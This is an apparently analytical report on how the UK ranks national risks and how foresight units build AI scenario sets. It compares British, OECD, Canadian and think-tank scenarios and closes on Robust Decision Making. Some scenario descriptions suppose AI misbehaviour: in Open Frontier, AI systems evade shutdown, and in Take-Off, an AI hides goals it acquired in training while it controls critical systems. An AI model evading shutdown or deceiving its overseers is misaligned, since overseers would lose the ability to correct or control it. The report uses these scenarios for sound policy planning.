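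For terrorism, cyberattacks and other malicious risks, the period is two years, because these threats can change much faster. Officials assess what the attackers intend, what they are able to do and how vulnerable the target is. They combine the three judgements into a percentage and put it on the same scale as the chance of a flood, although the flood figure may draw on decades of measurements and the attack figure relies more on judgement.

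Departments also estimate the scenario's impact in seven areas: human welfare, public behaviour, the economy, essential services, the environment, security and the international order. Each area has its own indicators, such as deaths, evacuations or interruptions to the water supply. In the process that the Inquiry's document describes, departments enter their estimates in a spreadsheet and the Cabinet Office converts them into scores.

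Scores can change without any new disaster. In 2026 the government raised the impact score for loss of drinking water to the highest level after further analysis showed that it would affect essential services much more than officials had expected.

### From the matrix to a plan

The two scores place each risk on a matrix with impact along one side and likelihood along the other. A future pandemic and a failure of the water supply share the most serious position in 2026, with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5. A national power cut has the same impact but a low likelihood.

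Under the older guide, a risk's position on the matrix determined the type of plan. The most serious risks were likely to need specific plans. For risks of limited or moderate impact, planners could rely on general preparations for consequences common to many emergencies. For risks with significant impact but lower likelihood, officials had to decide which approach to take.

Planners look for consequences that the scenarios share, such as mass casualties, contaminated ground or the loss of a critical service. They turn the findings into planning assumptions, which describe how large a problem the country should be able to handle. The government later uses these assumptions as the standard for the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how well prepared it is.

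The older method had departments list combinations of risks, but it scored only single events. "Linked" risks, such as a storm and a flood, share a cause or cause one another. "Compound" risks, such as heavy snow during a fuel shortage, make each other worse without a common cause. The 2026 register includes eight linked scenarios among its 95 entries.

### The time horizon and the likelihood floor

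The UK government has changed the time horizon of its risk assessment several times. Its *Fact Sheet 2*, which describes an early version of the assessment, gives a horizon of 20 years. The 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* covered the next five years. *Emergencies*, a 2019 written answer to Parliament from the Cabinet Office, gives a horizon of two years. According to the Cabinet Office's website, the current horizons of five years for non-malicious risks and two for malicious ones date from the 2023 register.

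Mengesha and colleagues write that the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The internal guide confirms both figures for the period before the 2023 changes. The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks.

The guide is inconsistent about the floor of 1 in 100,000. It applies the floor to the next year in one place and to the next one to two years in another. The second passage also gives the figure as 0.00001 per cent, which is 1 in 10 million, instead of 0.001 per cent.

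A department could also propose an attack without showing that it met the minimum likelihood, provided it had credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable. A terrorist using AI to make a pathogen would fit that test. An AI agent acting outside its instructions fits it badly because there may be no human attacker, so a department would probably have to show that the event met the minimum likelihood.

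The demand for evidence is a greater obstacle to including AI emergencies than the probability floor. Mengesha and colleagues point out that some forecasts put severe AI risks well above 1 in 100,000. But a steering group that distrusts those forecasts can set a risk aside as impossible to assess, however high the estimates are.

### What it means to call AI a chronic risk

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It assesses such risks separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which covers 26 of them. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science explain there that probability-based assessments work less well for long-lasting, systemic problems. They used evidence reviews, futures workshops and maps of how the risks affect one another.

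The AI entry describes present harms, such as biased decisions, fraud and the production of child sexual abuse material. It predicts that easier access to AI will help less skilled attackers, and lists job losses and an international arms race as longer-term uncertainties. It links AI to two acute risks on the register, a cyberattack and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, but does not discuss loss of control.

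Because AI is classified as a chronic risk, it has no worst-case scenario of its own, and therefore no likelihood score, position on the matrix or planning assumptions. It enters the register through other risks, because whenever a department updates an acute risk, it must show how chronic risks such as AI could make that risk worse.

This arrangement works well when AI strengthens a familiar threat. The department that owns the cyberattack scenarios can assume faster attacks or less skilled attackers and revise the scores. It is also reasonable for harms that build up gradually, such as bias in automated decisions, because an emergency team could not resolve them in a week.

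This approach works less well when the AI system is itself the problem, because there may be no acute entry to revise, even though an emergency that starts with an AI agent can be sudden. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was acute, though far too small to count as a national emergency.

Existing plans would still help with some of the consequences. If an AI agent cut off the electricity, hospitals would need the same generators as after a storm. But those plans would not cover how to find the agent's copies, who could order a cloud company to shut them down, or whether restoring the network would let the agent back in.

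In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next national risk register would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the science department's own AI risk register already contained such scenarios. The new entries that the government highlighted in July included failures of digital systems, attacks on water infrastructure and interference in democracy, but not loss of control.

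The government also updates the two documents at different speeds. Officials now revise acute risks on a rolling basis. The government has promised a new edition of the *Chronic Risks Analysis* before the end of the present Parliament, which can last until 2029. The current edition's account of AI could therefore be four years old before the government replaces it, unless departments keep up with the technology through their own entries.

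### Why an AI emergency is hard to rank

Experts' disagreement about probabilities would make it hard to place AI on the matrix. In an invented example, a regional flood has a yearly chance of 1 in 20 and would do 100 units of harm, so its expected harm is 5 units a year. An AI emergency would do 2,000 units of harm, but experts put its yearly chance anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50, so its expected harm could be anywhere from 0.2 to 40 units a year.

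| Yearly chance of the AI emergency | Expected harm a year | Rank against the flood | Official likelihood score over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | Lower | 1 |
| About 1 in 700 | 2.8 | Lower | 2 |
| 1 in 400 | 5 | Equal | 3 |
| About 1 in 100 | 20 | Higher | 3 |
| 1 in 50 | 40 | Higher | 4 |

The ranking depends on how the experts' estimates are averaged. The ordinary average of the lowest and highest estimates is about 1 in 100, which puts the AI emergency well above the flood. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference as equally important at any point on the scale, is about 1 in 700, which puts it below the flood. Statisticians use both kinds of average, so an official could decide the ranking through an undisclosed choice between them.

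The matrix reduces the problem because it scores impact and likelihood separately. If the AI emergency had the highest impact score, it would keep that score whether its likelihood was 1 or 4. A catastrophic risk can also get attention when its likelihood is low. The national power cut is one example, which the government lists among the most significant risks and gives a page of advice. Uncertainty about where a severe risk ranks is therefore a poor reason to leave it off the matrix.

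### The influenza plan and COVID-19

COVID-19 reached Britain within months of the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019). The foreword describes Britain's approach to resilience and emergency response as world-leading. The official in charge of the assessment later told a parliamentary committee that other governments saw it as a gold standard.

The assessment ranked pandemic influenza at the top of the register, and officials expected the plan for it to cover other diseases as well. According to the 2025 register, they reasoned that any new disease that people catch by breathing it in would probably resemble influenza in spreading fast at close quarters and leaving few easy countermeasures. A plan for influenza should therefore overlap considerably with a plan for another respiratory disease.

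Officials had planned for a very large influenza pandemic and a much smaller coronavirus outbreak, but the coronavirus pandemic that occurred was on the scale of the influenza scenario. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the parliamentary committee, told the House of Lords (2023) that the advice had been to expect up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus pandemic. He put the actual number by then at about 211,000.

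The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's 2011 influenza strategy dealt mainly with how to cope with a disease that would spread anyway. Officials had done much less work on how to stop one from spreading, so the country had no system ready to test people and trace their contacts on a large scale.

The Inquiry also found that, when assessing risks, officials had relied too much on a single scenario and focused too little on prevention. They had not properly examined how one emergency could set off or worsen another. They had also given too little weight to long-term risks and to the people most likely to suffer.

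Some of the influenza preparations were still useful. Officials used a draft bill for an influenza pandemic as the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Hospitals used protective equipment from the influenza stockpile, although it held no fluid-resistant gowns. Both helped because many pandemics require emergency powers and masks. The plan failed where the response depended on how COVID-19 spread.

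The pandemic case is weaker evidence against ranking than critics sometimes suggest. Pandemics were already ranked at the top, and a better estimate of their likelihood would not have corrected the plan. Officials made the mistake when they wrote the scenario and assumed that one disease could represent the rest. With AI the problem comes earlier, because there is no entry to rank for an emergency that starts with an AI system.

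### What the government has changed since

The Inquiry recommended that governments across the United Kingdom stop relying on a single worst-case scenario for each risk and assess a wider range. It wanted them to consider prevention, combinations of emergencies and the effects on vulnerable people. It also asked for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, regular challenge from outside experts, and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

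The UK government changed its structure quickly. In July 2024 the prime minister set up a single committee of ministers to oversee resilience. In a June 2025 progress report, the government marked the Inquiry's recommendation for a simpler structure as closed.

Officials have also changed the pandemic scenario to "disease X", an unknown pathogen, and give it a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the plan's first year, the approach now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The published worst case is still a single figure, half the population ill, with a note that the true share could be higher or lower.

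In the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), the UK Health Security Agency writes a separate worst-case scenario for each health hazard and scores it over five years. Separate scenarios make it harder to treat one familiar disease as representative of all the others.

The general method is changing more slowly. In the 2025 register, the government cited multiple and varied scenarios as an example of how it was applying the lessons of COVID-19. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office was still reviewing how to consider multiple scenarios across the assessment and planned to apply the results from 2027, seven years after the pandemic began.

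The government has also tested its plans in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. National departments, the devolved governments and local responders took part over three main days. The early findings informed a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, and the full report is due in the winter.

The Cabinet Office has promised independent panels to examine preparations for the emergencies with the widest effects, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. The panels draw on experts from outside government but are part of a Cabinet Office programme. The Inquiry had asked for a statutory body, which would be harder for ministers to ignore or abolish.

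### The case against ranking and the case for it

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee had criticised the method in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), before the Inquiry reported. The UK Parliament's summary of the committee's conclusions, *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, describes the system as deficient, too inflexible, centralised and opaque. The committee wanted the government to prepare for a range of scenarios, including some that Britain had never experienced.

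Members of the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning were thinking about AI. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one member said he had joined the committee hoping to deal with extreme risks from new technologies, but found that officials rarely looked more than two years ahead and had a bias against severe but unlikely risks. Sam Hilton had warned the committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that Britain was probably poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

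In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned engineers to carry out an outside review of the method used in its 2019 assessment, as the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* describes. In *Building resilience*, published in 2023, the Academy recommended using a wider range of scenarios and paying closer attention to how risks depend on one another. A pandemic plan, for example, needs to be tested against more than one pandemic scenario.

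In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK government agreed with the spirit of the Lords report. It adopted the longer horizon for non-malicious risks in 2023. It also moved chronic risks from the register to a separate process, which suits slow problems better but left AI emergencies without a place on the matrix. The older guide had let departments score a chronic risk as an increase over a set period, such as a rise in the number of people trafficked. A department could have scored AI-enabled fraud the same way.

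Another weakness is that departments assess the risks they are responsible for. A high score may bring a department attention and money, but it can also expose how little the department has done to prepare. Expert panels reduce this problem but do not remove it. In the Netherlands, a network of outside research institutes analyses and scores the scenarios for the national risk assessment. This gives ministries less influence over the scores, though it can leave the analysts further from the people who must act on the scores. Wales keeps its own classified register, for which officials and local responders adapt the British assessment to Welsh conditions.

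The best reason to keep ranking risks is that governments cannot prepare equally for everything. A minister who ignores a published score of 5 has to explain why, and a named department is responsible for the plan. Without a list, governments tend to spend money on the latest disaster or on what the best-connected lobby wants. Mengesha and colleagues, who want to plan for AI without estimating likelihoods, also warn that a government with no explicit process will react to whichever risk is in the news.

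Publishing the scores also gives outsiders more to work with than a vague promise to be ready for anything. A water engineer who thinks the government has underrated a burst main can challenge a particular number, and a hospital manager can see how long a power cut to plan for.

The government can address most of the criticisms without abandoning the list. The science department could propose two or three loss-of-control scenarios from its own AI risk register as acute risks. One department would then have to write the plan for them. The matrix would show each scenario as a bar covering the range of credible likelihoods instead of a single point. A bar from 1 to 4 would look less tidy than the entry for heatwaves, but it would show readers how uncertain the estimate was.

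## How foresight units build a set of AI futures

Officials tend to leave an emergency off a national risk register if they cannot score it. Foresight units avoid this problem because they don't rank their futures. Officials ask how well a policy would work in each future, so the result depends on which futures the unit writes.

### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is the clearest example of the method. A team drew up the scenarios in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit, with contributions from more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. The team used desk research and workshops to identify 27 uncertain factors, from the supply of computing power to public sentiment.

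The team grouped the 27 into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are important but hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can get access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The team treated important factors that looked fairly predictable as background assumptions in all five scenarios, such as a few companies staying at or near the frontier. If one of these assumptions is wrong, it is wrong in every scenario, so a policy that works in all five may still fail.

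For each uncertainty, the team wrote two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. On access, large companies keep the best models behind their own services at one extreme, and start-ups and open-source developers run models on their own machines at the other. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 32 combinations. The team admitted that this was an "unrealistically binary simplification", but needed it to keep the number of combinations manageable, and put the detail back when writing the stories.

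The team then compared each outcome with those on the other axes and dropped combinations that looked implausible or incoherent, leaving thirteen. Experts voted on these to help pick five that were diverse and interesting enough to become full narratives.

### General morphological analysis

The elimination step comes from general morphological analysis, a method for finding which values of several related variables can occur together. In an invented example with three variables, AI progress is slow or fast, one company leads or several do, and the leading companies fight a price war or don't.

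| World | AI progress | Leading companies | Price war between leaders | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | One | No | Yes |
| 2 | Slow | One | Yes | No |
| 3 | Slow | Several | No | Yes |
| 4 | Slow | Several | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Fast | One | No | Yes |
| 6 | Fast | One | Yes | No |
| 7 | Fast | Several | No | Yes |
| 8 | Fast | Several | Yes | Yes |

Worlds 2 and 6 contradict themselves because they combine a lone leader with a price war, which requires competitors. Removing them leaves six worlds. The contradiction involves only two of the three axes, so it rules out one world for each setting of the third.

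When there are many variables, checking pairs of settings for contradictions takes much less work than checking complete worlds. Nine yes/no variables produce 512 complete worlds but only 144 pairs of settings, and ruling out one pair removes 128 worlds. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 variables and cut them to nine yes/no variables. It tested triplets as well as pairs, because some contradictions appear only when three settings are combined.

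Some combinations are logically impossible, such as a price war in a market with only one company, but most exclusions in real exercises rest on judgement. The Centre ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China in worlds where AI has not greatly accelerated AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI a security priority without that acceleration. But a government could start racing because it wrongly believes its rival is close to achieving it.

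Another of the Centre's exclusions assumes that the leading developer is American. Unless an international agreement is in place, the Centre ruled out any future that combines a front-runner at least a year ahead of all competitors with an American lead over China of less than a year. These two settings contradict each other if the front-runner is American. If it is Chinese, both hold, because the leading American developer is behind and so its lead is less than a year. The exclusion therefore removes futures in which a Chinese developer is at least a year ahead and there is no agreement.

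The Government Office for Science has published notes on how the uncertainties affect one another, and many of the effects run in both directions. Poor international cooperation makes AI less secure, because countries in a race neglect safety, but serious safety failures could push countries to cooperate. So two careful teams could start with the same uncertainties and rule out different scenarios.

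### The British set of June 2026

The Government Office for Science built its current set of AI scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the science department. The set has six critical uncertainties, or axes, because the team made job losses a separate one. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis.

| Scenario | AI capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
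|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores mark positions within the range of plausible outcomes for 2030. Even at 1 on AI capability, systems are substantially better than those of 2026, and even at 5 on security, some people misuse them. A 5 on labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. The scores are approximate. For example, the published narrative gives Slow Burn a 3 for access, while an annex gives it a 2.

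The five scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at nearly all of them.

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 because of limits in computing power, data and current designs. AI writes nearly all code, but worries about reliability, legal liability and public opinion restrict its use, and it spreads about as slowly as electricity did in the early twentieth century. Job losses fall mainly on junior staff, and cyber defences generally keep up with attacks.

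The Open Frontier scenario has the same level of AI capability, but a conflict has disrupted the supply of chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with the best closed ones, and both businesses and criminals adapt them cheaply. AI can run cyberattack campaigns lasting weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

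In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker can, but people stay involved in most tasks and overall unemployment is stable. Dangerous incidents have led developers to make their systems safer and allied countries to agree on standards. The economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s.

Transformation Economy begins with equally capable systems and ends with recession-level unemployment. Two American companies supply most users, only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs, and most of the profits leave Britain.

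In Take-Off, AI systems automate AI research and improve themselves rapidly. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls access to the best systems, and China is close behind. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training and controls critical systems. It conceals its intentions so well that each warning sign looks like an isolated fault.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are a useful pair because they describe almost the same AI capabilities, yet one has stable employment and the other has mass job losses. Comparing them shows officials that AI capability alone does not determine what happens to workers. Slow Burn and Open Frontier are paired to allow the same comparison for security.

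### How officials are meant to use the scenarios

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In one, stress-testing, officials check a policy against all five futures to find where it fails. Suppose ministers want hospitals to buy AI tools only from licensed suppliers. In Transformation Economy, the list of suppliers is short and easy to police, but hospitals depend on two foreign companies. In Open Frontier, the licence does nothing to stop criminals who attack hospitals with a model they downloaded. In Slow Burn, the department has set up a licensing office for a small market. After the test, officials might keep the licence but put more of the money into hospital cyber defences, which help protect hospitals no matter who supplied the attacker's model.

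Backcasting starts with the future that officials want and works backwards to the present. If a health department wants every hospital to be able to run for a week without its AI tools by 2030, it might schedule full exercises for 2029, written fallback procedures for 2028 and new contract terms for 2027. In the remaining exercise, officials add a shock to a scenario: a trusted policy fails, a steady trend stops, or something unexpected happens. The shock can be good news, such as worldwide support for safety standards.

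The scenarios are deliberately broad, so departments have to work out what each one would mean for their own field. The health department did this by keeping the British framework but assuming high AI capability, and developed only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector to check whether the results were credible and complete.

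Its reasoning was that the strategic question for health is how the country uses advanced AI, not whether advanced AI will exist. That makes the exercise more relevant if progress continues, but it leaves out both futures in which progress slows. A hospital trust that cuts training for junior staff because it expects AI to do their work soon would run into trouble in those futures.

### What other sets vary

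The OECD's set of futures covers only AI capabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four trajectories, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It scores each trajectory on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, with 5 meaning roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress accelerates, AI systems reach 5 on seven of the abilities by 2030 and 4 on the two that involve the most physical work.

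Nine abilities with five levels each would allow nearly two million combinations. The OECD team narrows these down by assuming that the abilities keep improving at about the same relative speeds as now, and then describes eight variants in which this assumption doesn't hold. In "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI", for example, systems lack an ability that they have in the main version. Regulation, investment and public opinion appear only as influences on the speed of progress. The paper does not examine the effects of AI on jobs or security.

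In the paper's stalled trajectory, AI levels off at software tasks that take a person about four hours, at 50 per cent success. The paper used evidence up to October 2025, and this illustration was out of date by the time it was published in February 2026, when METR's figure was 12 hours. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the paper describes.

The Canadian exercise focuses on national security. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

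The organisers varied how fast AI capability grows, how reliably people can control AI, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. They used these to build five scenarios:

| Scenario | Situation | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI stays at about its 2025 level but becomes easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
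| Precarious Precipice | Advanced AI, short of human level, that users can mostly control | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between AI powers | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
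| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building one |

Three of the five scenarios involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that the organisers chose scenarios to bring out neglected risks, so the large share doesn't indicate how likely superintelligence is. Hypercompetition and Hyperpower have the same AI capability and degree of control, and differ only in the number of developers. Comparing them isolates the effect of that number, which the British scenarios hardly explore because at least two countries compete in all of them.

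The Centre for Future Generations includes government action among its variables, which are nine yes/no questions. One is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on AI development. Another is whether the United States and China have each launched a huge national AI project. The team left out job losses and public backlash because it saw them as consequences or causes of other things. It then grouped the most relevant of the remaining combinations of answers into about ten storylines.

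In the published version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, these became five futures with two endings each. The study arranges them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control the most advanced AI. It acknowledges that neither dimension has a precise definition and that each future's position is approximate.

Each future is described year by year, so readers can see where the paths divide. In "Plateau", progress slows and the leading company stakes its future on one last enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the results are disappointing, investors leave, and cheap, modest AI tools spread through daily life. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases the parameters of a similar model. Researchers break that model's safeguards within months, and automated hacking overwhelms small firms and city governments. A planner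 could use the result of such a run as an early sign of which path is more likely. The British scenarios mostly describe the world in 2030, so they show less about the order of events.

| Set | What varies | What stays fixed or in the background | Role of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | AI capability, access, security, adoption, job losses and cooperation | A common starting point in 2026 | Other governments act, but Britain adopts no new policy |
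| OECD, 2026 | Nine AI abilities, mostly rising together | The relative speed of each ability | Affects only the pace of progress |
| CIGI and the Privy Council Office, 2025 | AI capability, controllability and the number of leading developers | Adoption and job losses follow from the scenario | Each scenario comes with a suggested response |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | Nine yes/no events | Public backlash, job losses and speed of uptake | Treaties and national AI projects are among the variables |

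All four sets contain a slowdown and a sharp acceleration, but the teams overlap, so they did not reach this agreement independently. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also advised on or reviewed the British set and contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' work. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota were in the Centre's expert group, and Cass-Beggs used to run strategic foresight at the OECD. If these people share a blind spot, it may be in all four sets. The OECD paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, also contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026.

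### Five points among 15,625

Six axes with five possible scores each give 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, combinations, and the British set describes five of them. Many of the rest make little sense or are close to duplicates, since a world that scores 4 on adoption is barely different from one that scores 3. Using only the two extremes of each axis gives 64 combinations. The number of combinations covered matters less than whether the five scenarios leave out a type of world in which a policy would need to work.

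The five British scenarios omit at least one such type, a future with high AI capability and low adoption. In every scenario where capability reaches 3 or more, adoption is 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumes more capable AI will spread further, and that laws, habits or lack of access could keep adoption low even when capability is high. A few companies or armies would then have highly capable systems while most offices worked much as before. A plan that relies on widespread use of AI as its warning of danger would fail in that world, and testing the plan against the five scenarios would not reveal the flaw.

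Take-Off has a different weakness, because it combines the highest AI capability with the lowest security, the lowest cooperation and the greatest job losses. If a policy fails there, officials can't tell whether the cause was the speed of progress or the AI system's hidden goals. The other two trajectories have two scenarios each, which officials can compare, but Take-Off has only one. A second version in which AI advances just as fast but stays under control would help them separate the two causes. The Canadian set already has two such scenarios.

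Leaving out scenarios can also bias a policy test towards one answer. The Centre for Future Generations excluded worlds in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable, not because such worlds are unlikely. But a ban on open-weight models will look better in this set than it should, because every scenario with powerful open-weight models also includes large-scale misuse.

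Voting can select two similar scenarios, because people judge each one separately rather than by what it adds to the set. This seems to have happened with the five scenarios chosen in 2023, two of which the Government Office for Science later merged because they overlapped. A strange scenario that only two specialists understand may get only two votes, even if it is the one most worth testing. Votes may also favour scenarios that are easier to picture. When researchers discussed the first British set with members of the public, participants found the risks more tangible than the opportunities.

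A better procedure would be for experts to vote for the first three or four scenarios and for the team to fill the remaining places with those that differ most from them. A small group could also be allowed to add one scenario that the majority rejected. Either change would take a day or two of work.

In the British scenarios where progress continues on trend, by 2030 AI can handle tasks that take a person a month or longer. If the doubling times measured so far hold, METR's horizon would pass one month in 2027 or 2028, though METR's tasks are tidier than the work in the scenarios. A department that plans to be ready by 2030 may therefore find that parts of the scenario arrive early.

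### Why the scenarios carry no probabilities

None of the four teams assigns probabilities, though their reasons differ. Likelihoods were outside the scope of the British team's work. Hobbs and colleagues found that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of their trajectories and that experts had little confidence in their own predictions. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods but wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, instead of focusing on the most probable one.

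These are good reasons not to print precise percentages, but without them a minister has no guide to which policies to put first. Suppose a department can afford either retraining for office workers, which helps most in Transformation Economy, or a team that can shut down a runaway AI system, which helps most in Take-Off. The choice depends partly on how likely each future is, so the minister will probably rely on a private guess.

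The OECD's interviews suggest a middle course. The experts expected performance in 2030 to match the slowing and continuing trajectories, but they thought a much wider range was plausible, and some included superintelligence in it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota likewise call a complete stall unlikely but keep it as a scenario to mark the edge of what is possible. A foresight unit could publish such judgements for every scenario and name those who disagree. Ministers could then challenge the judgements, and the unit would not be claiming more precision than the experts have.

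### Why British policy is missing

The British scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new about AI before 2030. If a scenario already contained a licensing law, for example, officials could not use it to find out what difference the law would make. The team that built the first set accepted that such inaction was implausible. The team also left out largely favourable scenarios, because most of the experts thought that a good outcome would require government action.

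The 2026 set does contain a fairly favourable future, Augmented Growth, but it is hard to reconcile with the rules of the exercise. In this scenario, America's allies, including the Five Eyes countries, have agreed on international safety standards. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so its government must have joined an agreement that the rules leave out. A department that used the scenario to test a proposal for international standards would be adding standards that the scenario already includes.

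Because the scenarios exclude British policy, they also omit the government response that a crisis plan would set out. Take-Off describes an AI system that has taken control of critical systems, but not who in the British government would notice, which minister would decide what to do, or what power could be used to disconnect it. The Canadian table lists responses, but they are as general as "cooperate internationally" and don't name a team or a budget.

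The British report lists further limits. Its scenarios focus on technology and politics, so loneliness, job quality and inequality get less attention than job losses. Shortages of energy, data or computing power could hold AI back in more futures than the scenarios describe. Public trust might determine how far AI spreads, especially if distrust forces governments to intervene, but the scenarios exclude that intervention by design. The Centre for Future Generations, whose own scenarios took eight months to write, adds that a month or two of AI news can substantially change the expected path.

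### Whether scenario exercises change decisions

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them, which is evidence of demand. The health department's case study describes how its staff adapted and checked the scenarios, but it gives no example of a decision that the scenarios changed.

Experiments on topics other than AI give some reason to expect scenarios to affect people's choices. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the scenario hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and an uncertain future. They used a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as scenarios to some participants and as a forecast to others. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those shown scenarios more often chose strategies that performed well across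 the range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues studied how experts judged long-term investments in their own field. After working with a scenario, the experts favoured an investment more if it did well in that scenario and less if it did badly. Using several scenarios made them more inclined to choose flexible options but did not reduce their confidence overall, contrary to what advocates of the method had claimed.

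Neither experiment concerned AI or followed a real government decision to its outcome. But if a scenario can shift the judgement of experts in their own field, the team that picks the final five has more influence over policy than its disclaimers about prediction suggest. A department can limit that influence by testing its plan against at least one future the foresight unit left out.

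## Choosing scenarios by testing policies against many futures

RAND researchers developed Robust Decision Making, which uses tests of a policy to choose scenarios. Analysts run the policy through hundreds or thousands of computer-simulated futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. Those conditions become the scenarios that officials discuss. Foresight units usually choose their futures before anyone has tested a policy in them, so they may miss the one that would damage a particular policy most.

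In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out the method for decisions whose effects last for decades. They argue that any small number of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One foresaw businesses communicating by electric transmission, and another thought three hours would be a long day's work. A reader in 1893 could not have known which writers to trust, but a planner could have tested a policy against all 74 predictions.

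Starting from the policy also means that people don't have to agree on a forecast. An official who expects slow progress in AI and one who expects a take-off can both accept that a rule based on testing models before release will fail if models do their damage before release, even if they disagree about how likely that is. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a later summary of the method, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call this running the analysis backwards. They warn that starting from a forecast can lead to gridlock, because people argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or to overconfidence if everyone accepts a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

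### The steps of an analysis

Suppose a ministry wants to know how well release testing would hold up until 2030. An analysis would go roughly as follows:

1. Officials list their options. They start with release testing alone and may add other measures later.
2. They list the uncertain factors they can't control, such as how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones and how often AI agents cause damage during development.
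3. They decide how to measure success and what counts as failure, for example total losses above £10 billion.
4. Analysts write a model that estimates the losses for any combination of policy and uncertain factors. They run it for 1,000 different combinations of the factors.
5. An algorithm searches the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
6. Officials change the policy to deal with those conditions, and the analysts run the new version through the same futures.

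After the last step, analysts usually start again, because the revised policy has new weaknesses. If they believe it always does well, they can also test that belief by having the computer search for a plausible future in which the policy fails.

The futures should be as varied as possible. In their 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include futures that may turn out to be implausible, because leaving out an important one is the worse mistake. If a doubtful future proves decisive, people can examine it more closely and remove it if it is implausible.

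The failure threshold in the third step needs as much attention as the model. Lowering it from £10 billion in losses to £5 billion might raise the number of failures from 200 of the 1,000 futures to 450, and the conditions behind those 450 failures may be quite different. How much loss a country can accept is a political question, so ministers should set the threshold, and they should do so before they see which policies pass.

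### Scenario discovery

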